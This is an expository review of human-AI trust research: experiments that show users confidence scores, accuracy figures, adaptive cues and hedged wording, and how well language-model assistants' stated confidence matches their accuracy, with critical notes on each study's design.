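If people do neglect confidence when they also see accuracy, adding an accuracy figure to a display of well-calibrated confidence scores could do harm, because users might no longer notice when to overrule the system. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the accuracy figure where people decide whether to use the tool at all, and the confidence scores where they decide about single cases. This suggestion is based on what each figure is useful for, and it would need testing.

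### An experiment with each figure separately

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence and accuracy more directly, with 272 people in five groups. Participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 10 practice predictions and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. One group had no AI. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases, and the information they got about the model differed by group.

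The first of the four groups with AI saw only the predictions. The second also learned that the model was 80% accurate, and the third saw its confidence in each prediction. With each prediction, the fourth saw the model's overall accuracy of 80% and its accuracy for similar individuals. To calculate the accuracy for similar individuals, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of simple questions, to predict where the model would make mistakes. They then reported how often the model had been right in each set of cases the tree produced.

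Of the model's eight wrong predictions, four had a confidence score and a similar-case accuracy below 80%, which could warn participants, and four had both figures above 80%, which could mislead them. The table shows how the odds of following the model changed compared with the group that saw only predictions. Parentheses mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Shown with the prediction | Participants' accuracy | Odds of following right predictions | Odds of following wrong predictions with low figures | Odds of following wrong predictions with high figures |
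|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | – | – | – |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 32% higher | (38% higher) | (31% higher) |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 106% higher | 39% lower | 179% higher |
| Overall and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | 123% higher | 45% lower | 88% higher |

People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. The groups that saw confidence or similar-case accuracy did significantly better, but the other two did not. Showing the model's overall accuracy raised agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, although only the increase for right predictions was significant. Confidence and similar-case accuracy, which varied from case to case, helped people tell right from wrong predictions, but also made them more likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was high.

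Showing confidence alongside predictions improved users' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with showing predictions alone, or about one and a half more correct answers out of 40. This fits the earlier conclusion that showing confidence helps most when users can gain from overruling the system, since people alone were almost as accurate as the model, unlike in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

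Behzad and colleagues argue that similar-case accuracy gave slightly better calibration than confidence, because participants were less inclined to follow wrong predictions. But the differences were not significant, and the confidence group was slightly more accurate. The fourth group, which saw two percentages with every prediction, comes closest to testing overload. It did about as well as the group that saw one, so two figures were evidently not too many to use.

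The experiment doesn't test whether confidence and accuracy work better together, because no group saw both confidence and an accuracy figure. Feedback also makes the groups harder to compare, because every group with AI could use it to estimate the model's accuracy. This may be why stating the model's 80% accuracy made so little difference.

### Comparing neither, each alone and both

A direct test would randomly assign people to four displays of the same predictions: no performance information, confidence alone, overall accuracy alone, and both. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three experiments on ChatGPT-style outputs, one of which will examine accuracy and confidence together.

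The outcome of such a test depends on how the scores are wrong. The table shows how often an ideal user who is right 70% of the time without help would be right with each of three detectors. The first has calibrated scores, and the other two are the detectors from the earlier examples.

| Displayed confidence | Actual accuracy | Confidence alone | Overall accuracy alone | Both | Accuracy at each confidence level |
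|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 65% | 85% and 65% | 77.5% | 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 95% and 75% | 85% and 65% | 75% | 75% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 95% and 85% | 95% and 65% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy adds information beyond confidence only in the second row. An experimenter who used calibrated scores would find no benefit from showing both, even if people were excellent at combining them. The best experiment would therefore include all three kinds of detector and a fifth display that gives the accuracy at each confidence level.

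The experiment would also have to be large. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, participants' scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation, an experimenter needs about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference, so comparing four displays of a single detector would take about 800 people. With groups of about 54, the average in that experiment, an experimenter could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 points. Real users will probably gain less than ideal ones, so even 200 per group may be too few.

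Each participant should see both high and low confidence scores from the same system, so that the experimenter can distinguish people who ignore the scores from people who correct them. The experimenter should measure how often participants accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, and ask them how likely each output is to be right. Some participants should get feedback after every case and others none. The experimenter should also measure each participant's accuracy without the system, since the acceptance rule depends on it.

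## Changing the information in response to the user

The displays in the previous sections follow the same rules for every user. An adaptive display changes what it shows based on how the user seems to be relying on the system. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives two reasons for interest in these displays: constantly monitoring information cues can increase people's workload, and an adaptive system can suit the individual.

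A system with an adaptive display records what the user does, such as accepting or rejecting advice, and infers how much the user trusts it or is likely to rely on it. It then compares this estimate with its own capability. If the two don't match, it adds information, withholds some, or draws attention to something already on the screen, then repeats the process with the user's next action.

### Detecting overtrust from choices

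Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, in which people went on using an automatic inspection after its displayed reliability had dropped, used a simple version of this loop. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines overtrust by two conditions:

overtrust = user rates the drone above themselves, and the drone is actually less accurate than the user

Undertrust is the reverse. The system infers the first condition from the user's choice of automatic inspection. The researchers controlled the second by making bad weather cut the drone's accuracy from 90% to 50% and designing the images so that people would be right more than 75% of the time on average. If both conditions held at one checkpoint and at least one of the previous two, the participant received a cue. Depending on the group, it was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the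 message "This choice might not be a good idea."

Among the 116 participants, cues led people to change their choices, and one cue group had significantly higher sensitivity (d′) than the group without cues. Okamura and Yamada argue that users need new evidence to recalibrate their trust but won't get it while they keep making the same choice, so something has to interrupt them.

The two conditions can hold even when the user doesn't overtrust the drone in the usual sense. Suppose the user is right 90% of the time and the drone 80%, but the user estimates 60% for themselves and 70% for the drone. The system will detect overtrust, although the user underestimates the drone. A cue would still point to the better choice, but the user's main mistake is underestimating their own accuracy.

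### Choosing how much to show

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of display as a control problem. In the simulation, a robot surveys 15 buildings per mission and recommends light or heavy armour for searching each one. It is right 70% of the time, and half of the buildings contain gunmen. At low transparency, participants see only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency adds a bar showing how much danger the robot senses, and high transparency also adds seven thermal images from inside the building.

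The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, so the controller must choose actions without directly observing the state it is meant to influence.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency |
| Observations | Whether the participant agrees, and how long they take to respond |
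| Objective | Less time lost to searches and injuries, and faster responses |

The controller can choose only the transparency. After each response, it updates its estimate of the participant's state:

new probability of a state ∝ chance of this response in that state × probability that the participant has moved into that state

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Akash and colleagues estimated these chances from 196 participants who used fixed levels of transparency. The controller then picks the level with the best expected total reward, using an approximation that assumes the hidden state will become visible after the next action. The reward for each step is

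reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

Both rewards are negative numbers of seconds. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, and meeting gunmen while in light armour adds another 20 seconds. A second lost in searching counts the same as a second spent deciding at ζ = 0.5, and 19 times as much at ζ = 0.95.

With ζ = 0.5, the controller never used high transparency, because the images took too long to study. With ζ = 0.91 or 0.95, it showed the images when trust was very likely to be high, to stop participants from accepting bad advice. In *Trust-Based User-Interface Design for Human-Automation Systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) propose a method that does the opposite for operators of systems such as power grids, requiring more information when trust is low. Trust alone therefore doesn't determine how much information to show, since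 distrustful users may want to check the system and trusting users may need to check it to avoid accepting bad advice.

Akash and colleagues tested the three policies on another 197 people. Fixed high transparency led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed low transparency. The adaptive policies fell between the two on both measures, and came closer to high transparency as ζ rose. This shows that a designer can tune the trade-off between decision quality and speed, but not that adapting to the user helps. Switching between high and low transparency at random would probably also give results in between. To show a benefit from adapting, the adaptive policies would need to produce better decisions than random switching with the same average response time, and the researchers report no such comparison.

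It is also doubtful that the model measures trust. In the fitted model, participants with high trust agree with the robot 97.9% of the time and those with low trust disagree 99.7% of the time, so "trust" means almost the same thing as agreement. If the controller assigned equal probability to the two states, a single agreement would raise its estimated probability of high trust to 99.7%, and a single disagreement would lower it to about 2%.

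Agreement is a particularly poor sign of trust in this task. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so wearing light armour takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew the robot's accuracy and saw only its recommendations should therefore wear heavy armour every time. The model's estimate of this person's trust would be high after each heavy-armour recommendation and low after each light-armour one, though their opinion of the robot never changed. Akash and colleagues find that participants were very likely to be in the high-trust state when the robot recommended heavy armour. They call this overtrust, but also attribute it to caution, which seems the better explanation.

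### Showing confidence only when it would help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, skip the estimate of trust and predict behaviour directly. Their system, Pred-RC, uses a neural network to read the history of a person's tasks, choices and past cues. It predicts the chance that the person will give the next task to the AI, once assuming that they see the AI's confidence and once assuming that they don't. It shows the confidence if

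|reliance without the cue − AI's chance of success| − |reliance with the cue − AI's chance of success| > threshold

(The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its explanation and examples fit this version.) Raising the threshold reduces the number of cues shown. In one case, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, and the network predicted 34.9% reliance without the cue and 65.7% with it. Pred-RC showed the cue because it would narrow the gap from 50.5 points to 19.7.

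In the experiment, people saw 60 images of distorted characters and chose whether to read each one themselves or leave it to the AI. The AI was right on half of the images, but did much better on the styles it had trained on. Fukuchi and Yamada first showed cues at random to 151 people and used their choices to train the network, which predicted those choices with 81.6% accuracy. They then tested Pred-RC on 52 other people. They measured the F-score, which is high when people give the AI most of the images it can read and few of those it can't. The F-score fell when people saw fewer random cues, but the number of cues made little difference with Pred-RC.

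This is better evidence for adapting than the armour experiment, because it compares chosen cues with a similar number of random ones. However, the random group took part earlier, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. The F-score also does not account for whether people could read the images themselves, which they did correctly 84.4% of the time.

Pred-RC's rule also leaves out the user's own accuracy. Its target is a rate of reliance equal to the AI's chance of success. Under the acceptance rule, however, a user should always rely on the AI in a given kind of case if the AI is more accurate, and never if the user is. Suppose a phishing detector is 85% likely to be right about a website and the user is 70% likely to be right. If the user would accept the detector's verdict 85% of the time without a confidence score and 100% of the time with one, Pred-RC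 would withhold the score, because showing it would widen the gap between reliance and the AI's chance of success from 0 to 15 points. But the user should always accept the verdict, since the detector is more accurate. This flaw probably mattered little in the experiment, because the AI's estimated chances of success were mostly close to 0% or 100%.

### Estimating the user's own chance of being right

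The acceptance rule requires users to know their own accuracy, which they often misjudge. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system that estimates it for each case. Their participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using five attributes such as age and occupation. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The system turned those answers into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could edit. For a new case, it finds the 10 most similar past cases, applies the participant's rules to them, and checks the results against the known answers:

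user's estimated chance of being right = average over the 10 cases of [w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5]

w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance from the new case)

The less similar a past case is, the closer its contribution is to 0.5, the value for a guess. If the rules are right on 8 of the 10 cases and all 10 are at a distance of 1, the weight w is 2/3 and the estimate is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 70%. The system then compares this estimate with the AI's calibrated confidence.

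In a preliminary study of 30 people, estimated and actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.48. The estimates can therefore distinguish strong participants from weak ones to some extent, but the design depends on predicting *which cases* a person will get right. A more relevant result comes from the cases that only the person or only the AI got right. The method identified which of the two was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

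The main experiment had 289 participants after exclusions and an AI that was right on 14 of 20 cases. It tested three ways of using the estimate, along with a group that had no AI and a group that saw only the AI's confidence.

| Condition | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The case only | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | The AI's answer and both chances of being right | 75.8% |
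| Adaptive workflow | The AI's answer, but only after giving their own if their estimated chance was higher | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | An explanation, with the AI's answer hidden if their estimated chance was higher | 75.4% |

Only the adaptive workflow was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027, against 0.078 for each of the other two). The gain of 4.7 percentage points is about one more right answer in 20. Some of it may come from answering first rather than from the estimate, because answering first tends to make people rely less on an AI. No group always answered first, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of answering first from the benefit of choosing the right cases for it.

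The direct display depends on users believing its estimate of how likely they are to be right. Among participants who saw this display, 23% doubted the estimates and 25% said they ignored them. Participants also found the direct display and the adaptive workflow more complex than the plain confidence display. They did worse when the system hid a correct AI answer because it had judged them more likely than the AI to be right.

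### Telling users to slow down

A simpler response to poorly calibrated trust is to ask the user to be careful. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a University of Western Australia experiment in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice on missions for uninhabited vehicles. All participants worked with both low and high transparency. When their trust was inappropriate, participants in one group saw a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

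High transparency helped people use the advice more accurately and decide faster. It also lowered perceived workload and raised trust. The message did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency, although people might be expected to gain more from a detailed display when prompted to study it.

Unlike the drone's warnings, a message to check carefully doesn't tell users which way to change their minds. Users may also read it without slowing down. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, enforced a delay instead. Their participants answered science questions with help from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. If the rating was above 8, they had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's next answer before they could decide. The delay reduced overreliance.

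Srinivasan and Thomason also had the AI give reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both changes improved decisions at those moments, among laypeople and among doctors diagnosing described patients. Showing the same explanations every time generally helped less, and in the diagnosis task, constant supporting explanations reduced accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that timing matters, though the groups had only 20 to 30 people each. The comparison is also imperfect because explanations can change people's trust, and therefore which moments count as low or high trust.

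### When the system misreads the user

These interventions relied on people reporting their trust after every question, which few would do in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of answers and results. On new participants, the estimates correlated only 0.25 to 0.51 with reported trust. Their F1 scores for detecting low or high trust were at most 0.5, the score of a detector whose alerts are right half the time and which finds half of the real cases. An assistant using these estimates would often give reasons to doubt its answers to users who were already sceptical, or fail to give them to users who were not.

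Other systems avoid this problem by treating behaviour as trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish trust calibration from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI. The difference matters for a controller because someone who accepts advice because they are tired needs a different remedy from someone who thinks the system never fails.

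The system's estimate of its own capability can be wrong too. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust and intervenes when the gap exceeds a threshold. In 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, they found that the chatbot's estimate of its trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task, and that thresholds meant to make the system more sensitive at high risk did not do so. The gap narrowed in all six cases of overtrust in which the chatbot's output was corrected. But the system calculates both estimates, so a correction can narrow the gap by raising the chatbot's score without changing the user's trust.

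High trust is also not always a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason, whose thresholds depend only on the user's rating, acknowledge that it may be fine when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

### Informing users or steering them

A confidence score gives users evidence to weigh for themselves, whereas an adaptive display selects evidence for its expected effect on them. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant can give two users the same answer to the same question, but show a trusting user only reasons to doubt it and a distrustful user only reasons to believe it. Both sets of reasons may be accurate.

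Ma and colleagues deliberately use anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees, to increase reliance when the AI seems more likely than the user to be right. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a message saying that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds when it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not reduce underreliance, and any such effect would have depended on deceiving users. They oppose using estimates of trust to manipulate users and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

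Telling users that cues are selective creates a further problem, because they may read meaning into a missing cue. In one of Fukuchi and Yamada's examples, a participant gave the AI the first three images and it failed on all of them. Pred-RC showed no confidence score until the sixth image, because the researchers had set the threshold high to limit how often scores appeared. A participant who took the missing score as approval would have trusted the AI even more. The drone display avoids this problem by adapting only the warning and keeping its reliability indicator on the screen, where users can check it even when they get no warning.

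## Confidence and accuracy in language-model assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Accuracy and confidence are harder to define for an assistant than for a phishing detector. The detector gives one of two verdicts on each website, so its developer can count how many verdicts are right and attach a confidence score to each verdict. An assistant answers in prose and may have to explain a contract, fix a program or suggest a diagnosis. Its users also have other cues, such as an answer's length or how assured it sounds.

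### Accuracy without a fixed task

An accuracy figure describes performance on a particular set of questions, but people ask an assistant about almost anything. The figure depends heavily on which questions are chosen, even when they are all of one kind. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 85% of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the 336 they chose for an experiment.

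A model's accuracy can also depend on how much material it has to search. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models 41 questions about made-up financial documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 85% correctly when given only the relevant documents, but 68% when it had to find them among many others.

A long answer may contain an error even if each of its claims is likely to be right. If an answer makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A user who needs the whole answer to be right should therefore trust it less than a user who needs only one fact from it.

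### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and researchers can turn these probabilities into a confidence score. On a multiple-choice question, they read off the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to 100%:

confidence in A = P(A) ÷ [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

To measure a model's confidence in a short written answer, researchers can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. Some providers don't release these probabilities. The probability of a whole paragraph is also hard to interpret because it reflects the wording as well as the content. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" give the same answer but can have different probabilities.

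Repeated sampling gets around this. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same thing. The spread across the groups is the semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ (p × ln p)

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0, and if they split five and five, it is 0.69. Sampling several answers takes more compute than generating one. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain.

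The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number. This works with any assistant, but the number can differ from what the token probabilities imply. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared the two in a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time. Its token probabilities for the chosen piece averaged 97%, while its stated probabilities averaged 55%. The stated probabilities were far better calibrated but hardly better at separating right choices from wrong ones (an AUC of about 65%, compared with 64% for the token probabilities).

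Confidence scores are less useful to developers when they discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 79% for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task. It also gives an example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. If the developer withheld low-confidence answers until only 5% of the rest were wrong, more than half of the right answers would also be withheld, leaving users with fewer than 38 right answers per 100 questions instead of 75.

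### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Sánchez's six models each attempted the 41 questions three times and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. The table shows the answers that two of the models scored 90 or higher. Sánchez picked these two as the worst and best at varying their confidence.

| Model | Documents available | Answers given 90 or more | Average confidence | Right |
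|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Relevant ones only | 123 | 98.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | All | 118 | 98.4% | 81% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Relevant ones only | 97 | 94.5% | 95% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | All | 81 | 93.5% | 89% |

GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by about 16 points. It also gave nearly every answer the same confidence score, so the scores could not have helped a user decide which answers to check. Fable 5 was close to calibrated at this level of confidence, but less so when it had to search.

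These figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of the format of a date or sum of money. When the six models had all the documents, 72% of their answers marked wrong came with a confidence of 80 or more. A provisional correction of the grading lowers that share to about 50%. The results also may not hold for the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

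ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from earlier generations on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been in a particular place. They used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence will score about 0.19. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration.

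This does not follow, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, worse than the guesser. However, no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, was badly calibrated.

Calibration can also vary by subject. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model built for making decisions rather than conversation, with an expected calibration error of 2.0 points overall, 1.8 on language tasks and 7.5 on knowledge questions. Developers can train models to state better calibrated confidence, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies such training. A user who asks about many subjects still needs to know for which ones the training worked.

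### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) examined how confident people become in a model's answers when they see no confidence score. In the two main experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models, all since replaced, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o for trivia. The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal confidence, which they took from token probabilities.

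| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, in points** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| People's estimates, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People's estimates, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **AUC** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| People's estimates, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
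| People's estimates, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUC between people and the models the discrimination gap, and the difference in calibration error the calibration gap.

They also conclude that people overestimate these models' accuracy. For GPT-4o, the choice of questions explains some of this. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of the model's confidence, so far more of them were difficult than in a normal set of trivia. A person who expected GPT-4o's usual 85% accuracy would have overestimated it by 22 points. The choice of questions explains less for the other two models, because their accuracy on the chosen questions was closer to their usual level (55% against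 63% for GPT-3.5, and 50% against 51% for PaLM 2).

In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People's estimates rose with both the confidence of the wording and the length of the explanation, though the extra text did not help them judge the answers. Across the three models, the AUC was not really different for long explanations (54%) and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (57%). Both figures are low because the researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence.

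To find out what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they kept only the estimates where it already did. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. The last row of each half of the table shows the results. Matching removed more than half of GPT-3.5's calibration gap and about as much of its discrimination gap.

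The published gain is somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's calibration error was 20.3 points and its AUC was 65%, still clearly better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to take the wording more seriously.

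Matching a model's wording to its confidence did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants knew less than the models and gave the model's answer 82% of the time, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one, though an ordinary user could look one up.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Kim, Liao and colleagues had earlier tested hedging in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). When an AI search tool expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often. The paper reports that their answers also became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong ones. (Poelitz and colleagues summarise it differently, as lower acceptance without better accuracy.)

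Whether hedges improve decisions depends on where they appear. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings of their puzzle game, in which the person giving instructions could see the target pattern but not the AI's pieces. An instruction such as "the pink piece" might fit several pieces, so the AI was uncertain about what the person meant rather than about a fact.

In the experiment, 210 people took the instructor's point of view and decided whether to accept each of the AI's placements. Different groups saw different versions of the AI's messages.

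| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

People who saw the original messages could not tell right placements from wrong ones. A precise description helped, even without any expression of confidence, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Well-placed hedges further reduced acceptance of wrong placements while barely reducing acceptance of right ones. But the researchers added those hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones, which no real assistant could do.

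The group in the fourth row saw hedges that a real assistant could produce, because the researchers added them whenever GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were widely spread across the pieces. This group accepted fewer placements, both correct and incorrect, and was not significantly better at telling them apart than people who saw only the description. Participants accepted 49% of correct placements that had a hedge, compared with 87% for the same placements without it.

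This is weaker evidence against model-based hedging than it appears. GPT-4.1's confidence had an AUC of 65% across the whole game, but only 50% on the part used in the experiment, which is no better than chance. Wrong placements received 69% of the hedges, but they also made up about 64% of all placements in that part. The experiment shows that nearly random hedges are useless or harmful, but it did not test whether hedges based on a better signal would help.

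An assistant that doesn't know what the user means can also ask for clarification, but the three models in the study seldom did. When they saw the board as an image, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2%, and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Adding similar-looking pieces to the board greatly increased their errors but barely raised their stated uncertainty.

### Certainty, explanations and evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) combined a certainty figure with explanations in a fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, each with an AI's true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of the AI's uncertainty, and the third got no explanation. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used as evidence. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict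 or do more research.

Participants used the verdict 63% of the time when certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. They used 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones. The type of explanation did not significantly affect any of these rates.

The apparent effect of certainty may have come from the claims themselves, because each claim had a fixed certainty and there were only two claims for each combination of high or low certainty and right or wrong verdict. The percentages were also strange. One screen showed that a claim was false "with 31% certainty". If that were the probability that the verdict was right, the claim would be 69% likely to be true, and the AI should have given the opposite verdict. The researchers had calculated the figure from the entropy of the model's output, so it was not a confidence score in the usual sense, but participants had no easy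 way to know that.

Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Participants probably opened the documents more often because they were in the same window, and because participants had up to five minutes per claim and no other work to do.

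Warren and colleagues name Google Gemini's "Double-check response" feature and Consensus, an assistant for research questions, as deployed tools that already display evidence in the same window. For open-ended work, evidence has an advantage over an accuracy figure because it concerns the claim at hand, and the user doesn't need to know how well the assistant does on similar questions. But it takes longer to read than a percentage.

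### Confidence scores in a trivia tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced users also paid little attention to confidence scores. The researchers organised a trivia tournament for 23 skilled players. In one part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with their confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The 16 AIs came from different developers and used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

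The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A researcher watched the recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer.

| Reason for the revised answer | Share of decisions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The team's own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | – |
| Confidence scores | 2.2% | 52.3% |

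The 52.3% is probably based on only a few dozen decisions, and teams may have turned to the scores only when nothing else helped. A score can also influence players without their mentioning it, but Gor and colleagues found that confidence did not strongly predict switching either.

The teams had good reason to be wary, because confidence scores from different AIs were not comparable. One team, for example, had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The players saw no accuracy figures, so they could learn which AI was overconfident only from results. They became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed, although they cited an AI's reputation in just 2.0% of decisions.

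Checking whether two AIs agree is an informal version of repeated sampling and has the same weakness, because both can make the same mistake. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions, though the strength of this tendency depended on the grading. Gor and colleagues' figure of 100% is hard to reconcile with their finding that teams sometimes gave up a right answer when both AIs agreed on a wrong one. Teams also usually kept a wrong answer when one AI repeated it, even though the other AI was right.

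The players also judged explanations partly by appearance, tending to choose ones that contained quotations or shared words with the question. Coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were better signs that an answer was right. But players also preferred explanations that cited specific clues in the question, and these were more likely to be right.

### Checking in ordinary conversations

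People in experiments know that their task is to judge the AI. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how users respond outside experiments, using 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. These conversations took place between 2023 and 2025, mostly with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. A language model classified each user message as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it.

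Users checked or challenged the claim or recommendation in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies where they could check it. Wording that expressed uncertainty made little difference. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. When users wanted technical help, they checked these answers slightly more often but challenged them less often.

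The comparison is observational, and assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, where users would be more doubtful anyway. "Accepting" also includes users who looked the answer up elsewhere before replying, and the data omit users who read the answer and left. Still, there is little sign that ordinary hedging prompts users to question an assistant within the conversation.

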